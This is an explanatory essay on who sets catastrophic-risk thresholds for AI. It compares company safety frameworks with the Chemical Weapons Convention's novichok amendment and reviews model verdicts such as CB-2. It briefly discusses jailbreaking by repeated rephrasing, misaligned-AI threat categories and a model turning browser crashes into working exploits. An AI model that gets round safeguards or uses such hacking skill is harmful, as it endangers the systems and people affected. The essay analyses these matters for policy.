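# Who Decides What Counts as a Catastrophic AI Risk: Companies, Governments and the Public

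## How the task of defining catastrophic threats reached AI companies

A catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system will cause, or help someone to cause, harm on the scale of mass deaths or very large economic loss. The usual examples are major cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The companies that build the most capable models publish policies on these risks, which they call safety frameworks. Each company lists the severe harms it tracks, explains how it tests its models for them, and says what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Governments and treaty bodies have long made comparable judgements about weapons and industrial hazards, but companies make most of the judgements about AI models.

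Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, advertised a job in *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) that includes part of the work of defining catastrophic threats. The manager designs tests of what Claude can do with chemical weapons and explosives, and writes the threat models for those weapons. A threat model describes how a model's abilities could lead to harm, including who acts, with what help, and with what result. The manager also works with other teams to set safety benchmarks, turns chemical expertise into requirements for engineers, checks user traffic for violations and responds when a dangerous query comes in. The duties do not include deciding whether to release a model. Anthropic favours candidates who have worked for a national laboratory or for a body such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW),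 the treaty organisation in The Hague.

The post is one of many. Axios's *Help wanted* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Anthropic had 32 openings for people to prevent misuse of its models, in fields from explosives and nuclear weapons to financial scams. In September Anthropic sought someone to "own" its policy on conventional weapons, from firearms to autonomous systems that select their own targets. The job listing, *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026), makes that person responsible for defining "the boundary between the activities our models should and should not support".

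### Five decisions

A company that wants to say whether a model is too dangerous in some respect has to decide five things:

1. Which harms count. A kind of harm that a company or a law has chosen to track is a threat category.
2. By what route each harm could happen, which is the business of the threat model.
3. How to test a model for the abilities that the route calls for.
4. What test result triggers action.
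5. Whether a given model has produced that result.

Before releasing a model, a company may want to know whether it would help someone make a chemical weapon. Its staff must then decide what counts as one. They might include only agents that could kill hundreds of people in one attack, or also common industrial gases and poisons meant for a single victim. In March 2018, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Britain took the case to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a use of chemical weapons, but a company that counts only mass casualties would leave it out.

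The staff also have to decide which route an attacker would take. The attacker could be a teenager with no training, a chemistry graduate or a state laboratory, and each would need different help. If the staff settle on a graduate working alone and judge that planning the synthesis is the hardest step, they will test for something different than if they had judged delivery the hardest.

A company could test its model by setting it exam questions or by having chemists try to extract dangerous instructions from it. A more direct method is to run a trial with, for example, 100 chemistry graduates. Half get the model, the other half get only a search engine, and experts grade the plans they write for making a harmless stand-in chemical. Suppose 5 of the 50 without the model produce a workable plan, and 10 of the 50 with it. The difference is the *uplift*, or how much more people can do with a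 model than without it. It can be reported as ten percentage points or as a doubling, which sounds much worse. The uplift also depends on what the comparison group can use. If that group had been allowed to use last year's models, the uplift would probably have been smaller, and it would keep shrinking as the freely available models improved.

The staff also need a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or other action. For this company, it might be "significant help to a chemistry graduate in planning the synthesis of a nerve agent". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a review of company frameworks, Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds are similar qualitative descriptions of uplift.

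A *risk threshold* is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm, not as what a model can do. An example would be a limit of one chance in 1,000 per year that the model leads to an extra attack that kills 100 people. This is closer to what the public cares about and much harder to check. The number of extra attacks per year is roughly

N × (p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of people who try each year, p₀ is the chance that any one of them succeeds without the model, and p₁ is the chance with it. Suppose the model raises that chance from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If one person a year tries, the added risk is 1 in 1,000, exactly at the limit. If ten people try, it is 1 in 100, ten times over. The trial with the graduates gives no information about N, so a company that has measured uplift perfectly may still not know which side of a risk threshold it is on.

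Finally, someone has to decide whether this model crosses the threshold. With 10 successes against 5, luck could account for the gap, since a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the uplift runs from about minus 4 to plus 24 percentage points. One reviewer could fairly conclude that the trial found no reliable effect, and another that it failed to rule out a large one. The company could run a bigger trial, which would delay the release, or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Companies usually publish these decisions in a system card, a report released with the model that gives its safety test results. The policy researcher Javaid Iqbal Sofi (2026) observed in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* that companies release evaluations of whether their models could enable a pandemic, but do not typically give details on chemical attacks.

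### How states made these decisions

States have answered the same questions for chemical weapons by treaty since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty names it, a rule lawyers call the general-purpose criterion. The treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, set out what states must declare and open to inspection. The OPCW's guide for non-chemists, *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019), states explicitly that the schedules serve verification and do not define chemical weapons.

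Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals that have a history as weapons, or a high potential for such use, and have little or no peaceful use. It includes sarin, VX and ricin. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which industry may make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 2 lies between them. The criteria give no numbers or formula for telling whether a chemical poses a "high risk", a "significant risk" or simply a "risk" to the purpose of the treaty, so diplomats decide after taking scientific advice.

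The schedules stayed the same for 23 years. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) traces the first change, which followed the Salisbury poisoning. The agent used there belonged to a family that the open literature calls novichoks, and none of the schedules listed it. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition to Schedule 1. Russia, which denied Britain's accusation that it was involved in the attack, proposed five additions of its own in November. The OPCW's Director-General evaluated both proposals. In January 2019 the 41-member Executive Council adopted the joint proposal by consensus, though Russia dissociated itself from the decision. In February the Council voted down the Russian package, largely because OPCW staff had found that one of its five parts did not meet the requirements for Schedule 1.

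Member states then had 90 days to object. Russia used this right to contest the joint proposal, while Burundi challenged the Council's vote against the Russian package. Both proposals therefore went to the full conference of member states, which in November 2019 adopted the joint proposal and a modified Russian proposal together, by consensus. The change took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the first formal request. That August, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that combined features of several of the newly listed chemicals but was not itself on any schedule. The general ban still covered it. Kelle concludes that a list can never fully put a general prohibition into practice.

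The OPCW has inspection powers to go with the lists. States must declare their past and present chemical weapons, as well as facilities that handle scheduled chemicals above set amounts. OPCW inspectors check these declarations on routine visits. If one state suspects another of cheating, it can request a challenge inspection, and there are also procedures for investigating alleged use of chemical weapons. National Authority CWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from the Indian government office responsible for the treaty, describes these arrangements. States define the category of chemical weapons, list the chemicals and set the amounts that trigger a declaration, while a separate international staff checks the facts.

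Governments have made similar choices about disasters and accidents. Britain has published a National Risk Register since 2008, in which officials rate hazards, from pandemics to chemical attacks, by likelihood and impact. Nuclear regulators have also published numerical goals. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that, for an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. That limit is about 5 in 10 million per year. It is a risk threshold, and it reflects a judgement about risk tolerance, meaning how much risk a society or organisation is willing to bear. The commission invited public comment on a draft before adopting the goal.

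In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan recommend that AI risk management borrow from nuclear energy and aviation. Some parts are easier to borrow than others. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody has comparable figures for how many people will try to make a weapon with a chatbot.

### From the first frameworks to Seoul

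The OPCW's authority does not extend to language models. The general obligations in Article I of the Convention, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, fall on "each State Party". Inspectors can enter a private chemical plant because the plant's government has declared it and agreed to let them in. A language model holds no scheduled chemicals. Sofi points out that the OPCW, despite having 193 member states, cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its model tests for outside review.

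The OPCW's own advisers have not asked for that power. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of 15 experts, makes 16 recommendations. The group wants the organisation to keep a list of vendors whose AI tools plan chemical syntheses, to "attempt to raise awareness" among them, and to build partnerships with AI developers. It also wants a list of warning signs of misuse for national authorities. These steps are modest compared with the problem the group describes. Thousands of possible relatives of known warfare agents may be about as lethal and fall outside current controls. Monitoring purchases of chemicals and equipment may give "only a partial picture" where a customer can design a molecule with AI and order the synthesis from a remote laboratory.

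By the time that report came out, companies had been writing their own rules for more than two years. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. Each company chose the threats, described the levels of danger and made the final decision itself.

In May 2024 governments backed this arrangement. On the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, China's Zhipu.ai and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond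 which it would consider a severe risk "intolerable". Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

Each company was left to set those thresholds. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) preserves the full text, which provides for "input from trusted actors", including home governments "as appropriate". The thresholds should also align with international agreements that the home government has joined, which would include the Chemical Weapons Convention. A company may base them on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors, and should explain how it arrived at them. All of this is voluntary, and companies have been uneven in keeping the promise to explain. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had not said how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind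 referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details.

Governments had meant to do some of the work themselves. On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the point at which risks become severe, such as when a model could meaningfully help non-state actors to obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models", and countries would together set "thresholds where risks become severe".

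The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit, but it met in Paris in February 2025 and produced no shared thresholds. The companies' part of the plan went ahead without them. More organisations had joined the company commitments by the time of the summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Some who welcomed the commitments expected law to follow. In the UK government announcement, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the AI company xAI, called them a foundation for domestic regulation. California and the European Union have since begun requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish a risk framework, Sofi notes. Companies still have a great deal of discretion in writing these frameworks.

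### Three tests of legitimacy

Whether companies should define catastrophic threats is a question of legitimacy, a decision-maker's right to settle a matter for others. The tests of legitimacy that scholars use most often come from two political scientists, Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt. Both studied the European Union, where officials whom voters do not directly elect make rules for hundreds of millions of people. Scharpf separated "input" legitimacy, which comes from the participation of the people affected, from "output" legitimacy, which comes from solving their problems. In 2013 Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, which depends on how open, accountable and transparent the process is. In everyday words, the tests are consent (did those affected have a say?), procedure (are the reasons open to challenge?) and results (does it work?).

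The novichok amendment followed a sound procedure. The criteria were public, the Director-General evaluated each proposal against them, and any member state could object and force a decision by the full conference. Consent was indirect, since citizens took part only through their governments. The results were mixed, because the amendment took 20 months and an unlisted agent turned up weeks later. A company can change a threshold as soon as its leadership agrees, which is an advantage when models improve every few months. But the people a chemical attack would injure have no vote on the change, and under the Seoul commitments companies promise outsiders an explanation but give them no way to object.

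Schmidt argued that good results and strong consent can each partly make up for weakness in the other. In her account, good procedure cannot replace either, but bad procedure can damage both. The companies must therefore rely heavily on results, which are hard to observe when the harm is rare. If the chance of an AI-assisted chemical attack were 1 percent a year, there would be about a 90 percent chance of ten years passing without one. At 5 percent a year, the chance would still be about 60 percent. A decade without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that a company had set its thresholds correctly.

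## What company frameworks count as catastrophic

Anyone who wants to judge a company's thresholds has to start with what the company has written down, because a decade without a catastrophe would prove little about whether they were right. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks that cover biological and chemical weapons, but the frameworks differ on how bad an outcome has to be to count as catastrophic.

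OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes catastrophic risks in a footnote as those of the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no figure. Anthropic says it uses the term in its plain meaning and handles legal definitions in separate documents. In 1988 Iraqi forces killed an estimated 5,000 people with chemical weapons in the Kurdish town of Halabja. A similar attack today would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it is debatable whether it would fit Anthropic's description of catastrophic risk, since it would not threaten human survival or the global order.

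The documents also differ in age. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the fifth text in less than five months. OpenAI's framework is version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet Californian and European law, and called the older document the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from late October, still uses the older document's three threat categories. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The table below describes the 2025 texts from Meta and xAI, which are both among the twelve policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

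| Company and text | Threat categories | What reaches the threshold | Who rules on it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | An ability, such as significant help to people with basic technical training in making and using a known weapon | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards against misuse and theft, and published Risk Reports; no unconditional promise to pause |
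| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | An ability, at two levels called High and Critical | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; misalignment and AI research | For misuse, uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" (version 3.0 wording) | Internal governance bodies | Security and deployment safeguards |
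| Meta, 2025 | Cyber; chemical and biological | How far the model enables a listed threat scenario | A leadership team | High: no release until safeguards lower the risk. Critical: stop development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use, chiefly weapons and cyberattack; loss of control | For malicious use, behaviour: the model answers 1 in 20 or more restricted queries | Company staff | More safeguards before release |

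In every case, the people who judge a model's risk work for the company that built it. Anthropic's procedure is the most detailed. Its experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, colleagues criticise the draft, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination". The officer also decides what the policy means where its wording is unclear. Anthropic then informs its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. Both must approve a report in advance only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models.

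Google DeepMind wrote a governance section for version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary in an AI risk newsletter, welcomes the update overall but calls that section thin, and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

### How the selection rules leave out slow harms

OpenAI adds an ability to its tracked categories only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Meta similarly requires an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

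There is a good reason for rules like these. If a harm builds slowly, courts, regulators and the company itself have time to notice it and respond. They would not have that time with a released virus, so a company with limited staff might sensibly prepare for the virus first. But the rules exclude some large harms from the framework altogether, instead of just giving them lower priority.

Suppose AI models make scams so cheap that 10 million people lose $5,000 each to fraud over five years. The total is $50 billion, well short of the hundreds of billions that OpenAI requires. With 100 million victims it would be $500 billion, which is enough. But people committed fraud long before AI, so OpenAI would have to decide that the larger scale or lower cost made this fraud new. It would also have to decide whether losses that arrive one at a time, and that banks can partly refund, are immediate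 or irreversible. Reasonable people could answer no and exclude the whole $500 billion. Meta's 2025 framework, however, lists widespread economic damage from scams among its cyber outcomes, so a company can stretch these tests when it thinks a harm is important enough.

The plausibility test requires a causal pathway from the model to the harm. That pathway is easy enough to trace for a poisoning but much harder for a gradual loss of trust in news or elections, where AI would be one cause among many and no single use of a model would do the damage. The requirement that a danger be measurable excludes any danger for which nobody has built a good test, however large it might be. Researchers have spent years building tests of biological knowledge and hacking skill, and far less time on tests of slow political damage, so the list of risks tends to follow the existing tests.

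A slow harm can still, in principle, qualify as irreversible. For example, a public that has stopped believing election results might never trust them again. But to add such a harm to the list, someone at the company would have to show in advance that no remedy would work, which is close to impossible.

OpenAI's category of AI self-improvement fits the tests awkwardly, because a model that speeds up AI research could injure people only indirectly. Anthropic justifies its similar threshold on the grounds that faster AI progress could make all the other threats develop very quickly. The same reasoning could justify including persuasion, since a population that AI systems can easily manipulate is more exposed to many other harms. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework, while OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its own.

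Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to state the criteria the company used to choose its threat models, rather than setting a fixed list of tests. Anthropic also says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and it addresses the others through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. A harm outside the framework may therefore still get attention, but without a threshold or a Risk Report.

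### Chemical, radiological and nuclear attack

Anthropic and OpenAI put chemical and biological weapons in the same category in their frameworks, but they give most of their attention to biology. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons applies to "chemical and biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm", which a footnote narrows to weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Official counts put deaths from COVID-19 at about seven million. Nerve agents do not spread from person to person, and it is hard to think of a chemical attack by a small group that could kill nearly that many people, so in practice the threshold is about pandemics.

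Testing is also uneven between chemical and biological risks. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic gave about one page to chemical risk evaluations and about nine to biological ones. OpenAI's addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for the life sciences, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", including virology troubleshooting, a screen of how coronaviruses enter cells, and a test on viruses that infect bacteria. None of the test titles mentions chemical weapons, though the document lists medicinal chemistry among the model's beneficial abilities. The addendum is weaker evidence than the Anthropic card, which describes a general-purpose model, because a life-sciences model is bound to get more biology tests than most.

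A company could use expected deaths to defend some of the imbalance, but not all of it. In an invented example, a chemical attack that kills 100 people has a 1 in 10 chance of happening each year, and an engineered pandemic that kills seven million has a 1 in 100,000 chance. The expected deaths are 10 a year from the attack and 70 from the pandemic, so the pandemic deserves more attention even though it is 10,000 times less likely. But the chemical attack still accounts for an eighth of the total, and a framework that counts only events with thousands of victims gives it no weight.

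The Tokyo subway attack of 1995, the best-known chemical attack by a non-state group, would fall into that gap. Members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on five trains, killing 14 people and injuring thousands, most of them mildly. The attack would probably not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but help with making sarin would still fall under its High threshold, which covers help with known chemical threats. Staff designing a test have to decide whether to follow the definition or the threshold.

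Company frameworks cover radiological and nuclear weapons even less. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for either, though the company covers both threats in its Frontier Compliance Framework, the separate document it wrote to comply with the law. OpenAI lists them among its research categories, which are areas it studies but for which it has set no level that triggers safeguards. Google DeepMind puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in one category.

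### Cyberattack

Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, a model reached the cyber threshold if it gave enough help with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the chance of an outcome multiplied by the damage it would do, so an uplift trial alone cannot show whether a model has reached this threshold. Staff also have to estimate the number of attackers and allow for how defenders use the model. Expected harm could fall even as a model gets better at hacking, if the model helps criminals break into hospital networks but also helps hospitals find and fix the same weaknesses sooner.

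OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what a model can do. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-protected target. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. In principle, a good enough laboratory test could show whether a model has reached either threshold without anyone estimating the number of attackers, although words like "many" and "well-defended" are open to dispute.

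This threshold has already had an effect. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Staff had run the tests over the previous few days, consulted experts, and reached the conclusion the night before. The announcement was unusually open, but OpenAI had not worked out how it would respond to Critical capabilities when it wrote the framework, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, noted. The commentary also expressed concern about the cyber thresholds in particular, because cyber was the only category that would trigger safeguards against a misaligned model.

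Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had no cyber threshold in version 3.0, the February 2026 edition, and version 3.4 did not add one. The company still tests its models for hacking skill and acts on the results. It gave direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, only to vetted people and organisations. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, which matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test that Anthropic reported, and it temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework also covers cyberattack. Anthropic's customers may therefore be no less protected than OpenAI's. But because the main policy sets no cyber threshold, outsiders cannot accuse the company of having passed one.

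xAI's 2025 framework did contain a number, but for behaviour. The company aimed to release models that answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for help with things such as weapons. That rate sounds low until someone asks more than once. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, a person who rephrased the question 20 times would have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. The measure also gives no indication of how useful the answer would be. A weak model that answers everything would fail, and a very capable one that answers 1 request in 25 would pass.

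### The verdicts on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it.

CB-2 covers new weapons on the scale of COVID-19. The imagined attacker is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team would normally need to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if the team could use it in the specialist's place, from designing the agent to spreading it. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so it stays fixed as newer models come out.

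Anthropic has found CB-2 harder to rule out as its models have improved. It concluded that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On September 1, it concluded "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short.

Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model treats it as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. The summary argues mostly that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not overcome several weaknesses that, in Anthropic's view, had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Comparison is a reasonable way to assess a model that is nearly the same as the last one, but it makes the verdict on Opus 5.5 depend on the verdict on Mythos 5.1, about which Anthropic was already somewhat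 uncertain. If each model is judged against the one before it, a long series of modest improvements could carry a model past the threshold without any single step looking large.

Anthropic's judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, was again that it had not crossed CB-2. The published evidence included an exercise in which teams worked with the model for up to 16 hours on difficult scientific scenarios. One concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card by a writer who covers each major release, quotes the main results:

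- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. The figure for Opus 5.5 had been 8.4.
- Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought the task would have been impossible in 16 hours without the model. In the rare-earth scenario, 14 of 16 thought so.
- No report from any team, with this model or earlier ones, had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
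- The model still made "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only loosely relevant and overestimating how new its ideas were.

The first two results show that the model saves experts a great deal of time. Fifteen eight-hour working days come to 120 hours, seven and a half times the teams' time limit. The estimate had also nearly doubled in the seven weeks since Opus 5.5, though different teams and submissions could account for part of that. But CB-2 is about whether the model can replace a rare specialist, not how much time it saves. The low feasibility scores and poor scientific judgement suggest that the model cannot, so Anthropic's verdict fits the evidence.

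The evidence has weak points. A score of 3 out of 10 would be easier to interpret if we knew what world-leading specialists would score on the same task. The teams also reported serious practical problems with the products and tools they used, which were not necessarily the model's fault. A team with better tools might have scored higher, so the exercise could understate what a well-funded attacker would achieve. The participants believed they could not have finished without the model, but they did not try.

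Anthropic had not said what score would have counted as crossing the CB-2 threshold. In its policy, the company admits that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict on Mythos 5.2 and thinks that most such decisions turn out well, but he describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going on "vibes". He asks what higher number would have triggered CB-2, and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

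Outsiders had raised a related concern about the previous model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for that verdict and noted how much it depended on exercises with human participants. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of, in which a model designs RNA sequences, came from the May system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Exercises with people are closer to the real threat than automated tests, but they are slow, involve small groups and are hard for others to repeat.

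The CB-2 verdict has limited practical consequences. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to a wider set of dangerous uses and to share with policymakers its analysis of the most likely routes to an attack. It had already given Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards that it used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the generally available versions of its Mythos models, which shows that a company can add safeguards even when the verdict is in doubt. Crossing would matter more under Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which call for much stronger security against model theft, but Anthropic does not promise to follow those on its own.

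A numerical threshold also requires judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at double its earlier rate and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. In the policy's example, if the resources that go into a model, adjusted for better algorithms, normally grow ninefold in a year, doubled progress means two years' growth in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). In November METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3 times. Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who had accepted the biology verdict, objected to this ruling.

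Part of the difficulty is that the threshold is set on progress, which need not speed up by the same factor as research. In February, when Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, it acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### SaferAI's grades for twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made the most detailed attempt to grade the frameworks as a group. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria based on practice in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses and evaluates them, reduces them, and governs the process.

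The twelve companies' total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice in the group on every criterion would score only 52 percent, so much of what they were looking for did not exist at any of the companies.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. To score well, a company would have to state a risk threshold, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for reactor accidents. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives an amount of harm but no probability, so readers cannot tell whether the company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an event or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but it sets no limit on either.

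SaferAI also marked companies down for discretionary wording, which lets a company skip a step without breaking its own policy. In its current text, Anthropic still commits only to "usually" seek feedback on a Risk Report from trusted outsiders, and describes its safety roadmap as public goals, not hard commitments. Some flexibility is sensible, but outsiders cannot hold a company to a promise to seek feedback if it may decide case by case whether to consult anyone.

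The study grades only written policies, so a company could score well while ignoring its policy, or badly despite having careful staff. The totals also depend on the weights SaferAI chose. A framework that earned 60 percent for governance and 10 percent for risk tolerance would average 35 percent if the two counted equally, but 22.5 percent if risk tolerance counted three times as much. SaferAI's researchers also had to judge how well each text met each criterion, so small differences between companies mean little. The low marks for risk tolerance are more reliable because all twelve companies received them. The grades predate Anthropic's complete rewrite of its policy in February 2026 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

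## The case for leaving the judgement with the companies

SaferAI's low marks do not show that anyone else would have written better policies. Defenders of company judgement can accept much of the criticism and still argue that the companies were the right ones to start. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea behind the frameworks in 2023, made the fullest case for this view in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025.

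His primer is about if-then commitments, in which a company promises to delay a model that can do X until protections Y are in place. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that consumers had no easy way to get that help. People who disagree about how soon the danger will come can still agree on such a promise, because it requires the protections as soon as a model has the dangerous capability, and if no model ever does, companies pay for little more than the tests.

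The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, adds that countries generally agree on which risks are extreme, while their views of other AI risks may vary with culture. Hardly anyone wants nerve agents to be easier to make, for example. If the public already agrees on which outcomes to prevent, most of the remaining work is engineering, which the companies have the staff to do.

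The case for the companies comes down to four arguments:

1. Judging a model means working with it, and the developer's staff can do that weeks before anyone else. Harm could begin in those weeks. So the developer has to make the first judgement.
2. Someone must decide whether each new model is safe to release. No public body had the staff, the access and the legal power to do it. So if the companies had not decided, nobody would have.
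3. AI abilities change faster than laws, and nobody yet knows which tests best predict real harm. So rules that outsiders write early will fix the wrong thresholds, while a company can correct its own within weeks.
4. Legislators write better rules when they can see what has worked. Companies can try out thresholds and safeguards now. So their frameworks give legislators a tested draft.

### What Anthropic saw in Claude Mythos Preview

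On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review of its behaviour first, which it had never done before. On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of its hacking skill.

The usual tests had become too easy to be informative. Mythos Preview solved all 35 exercises that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges, in all ten attempts. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, it scored 83 percent, against 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic therefore relied more on what the model could do to real programs. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's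 developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could exploit flaws as well as find them. It gave the model crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably, nearly always with the same two bugs, and still beat the older models when testers removed those two bugs. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so success did not mean that the model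 could take over an ordinary Firefox user's machine.

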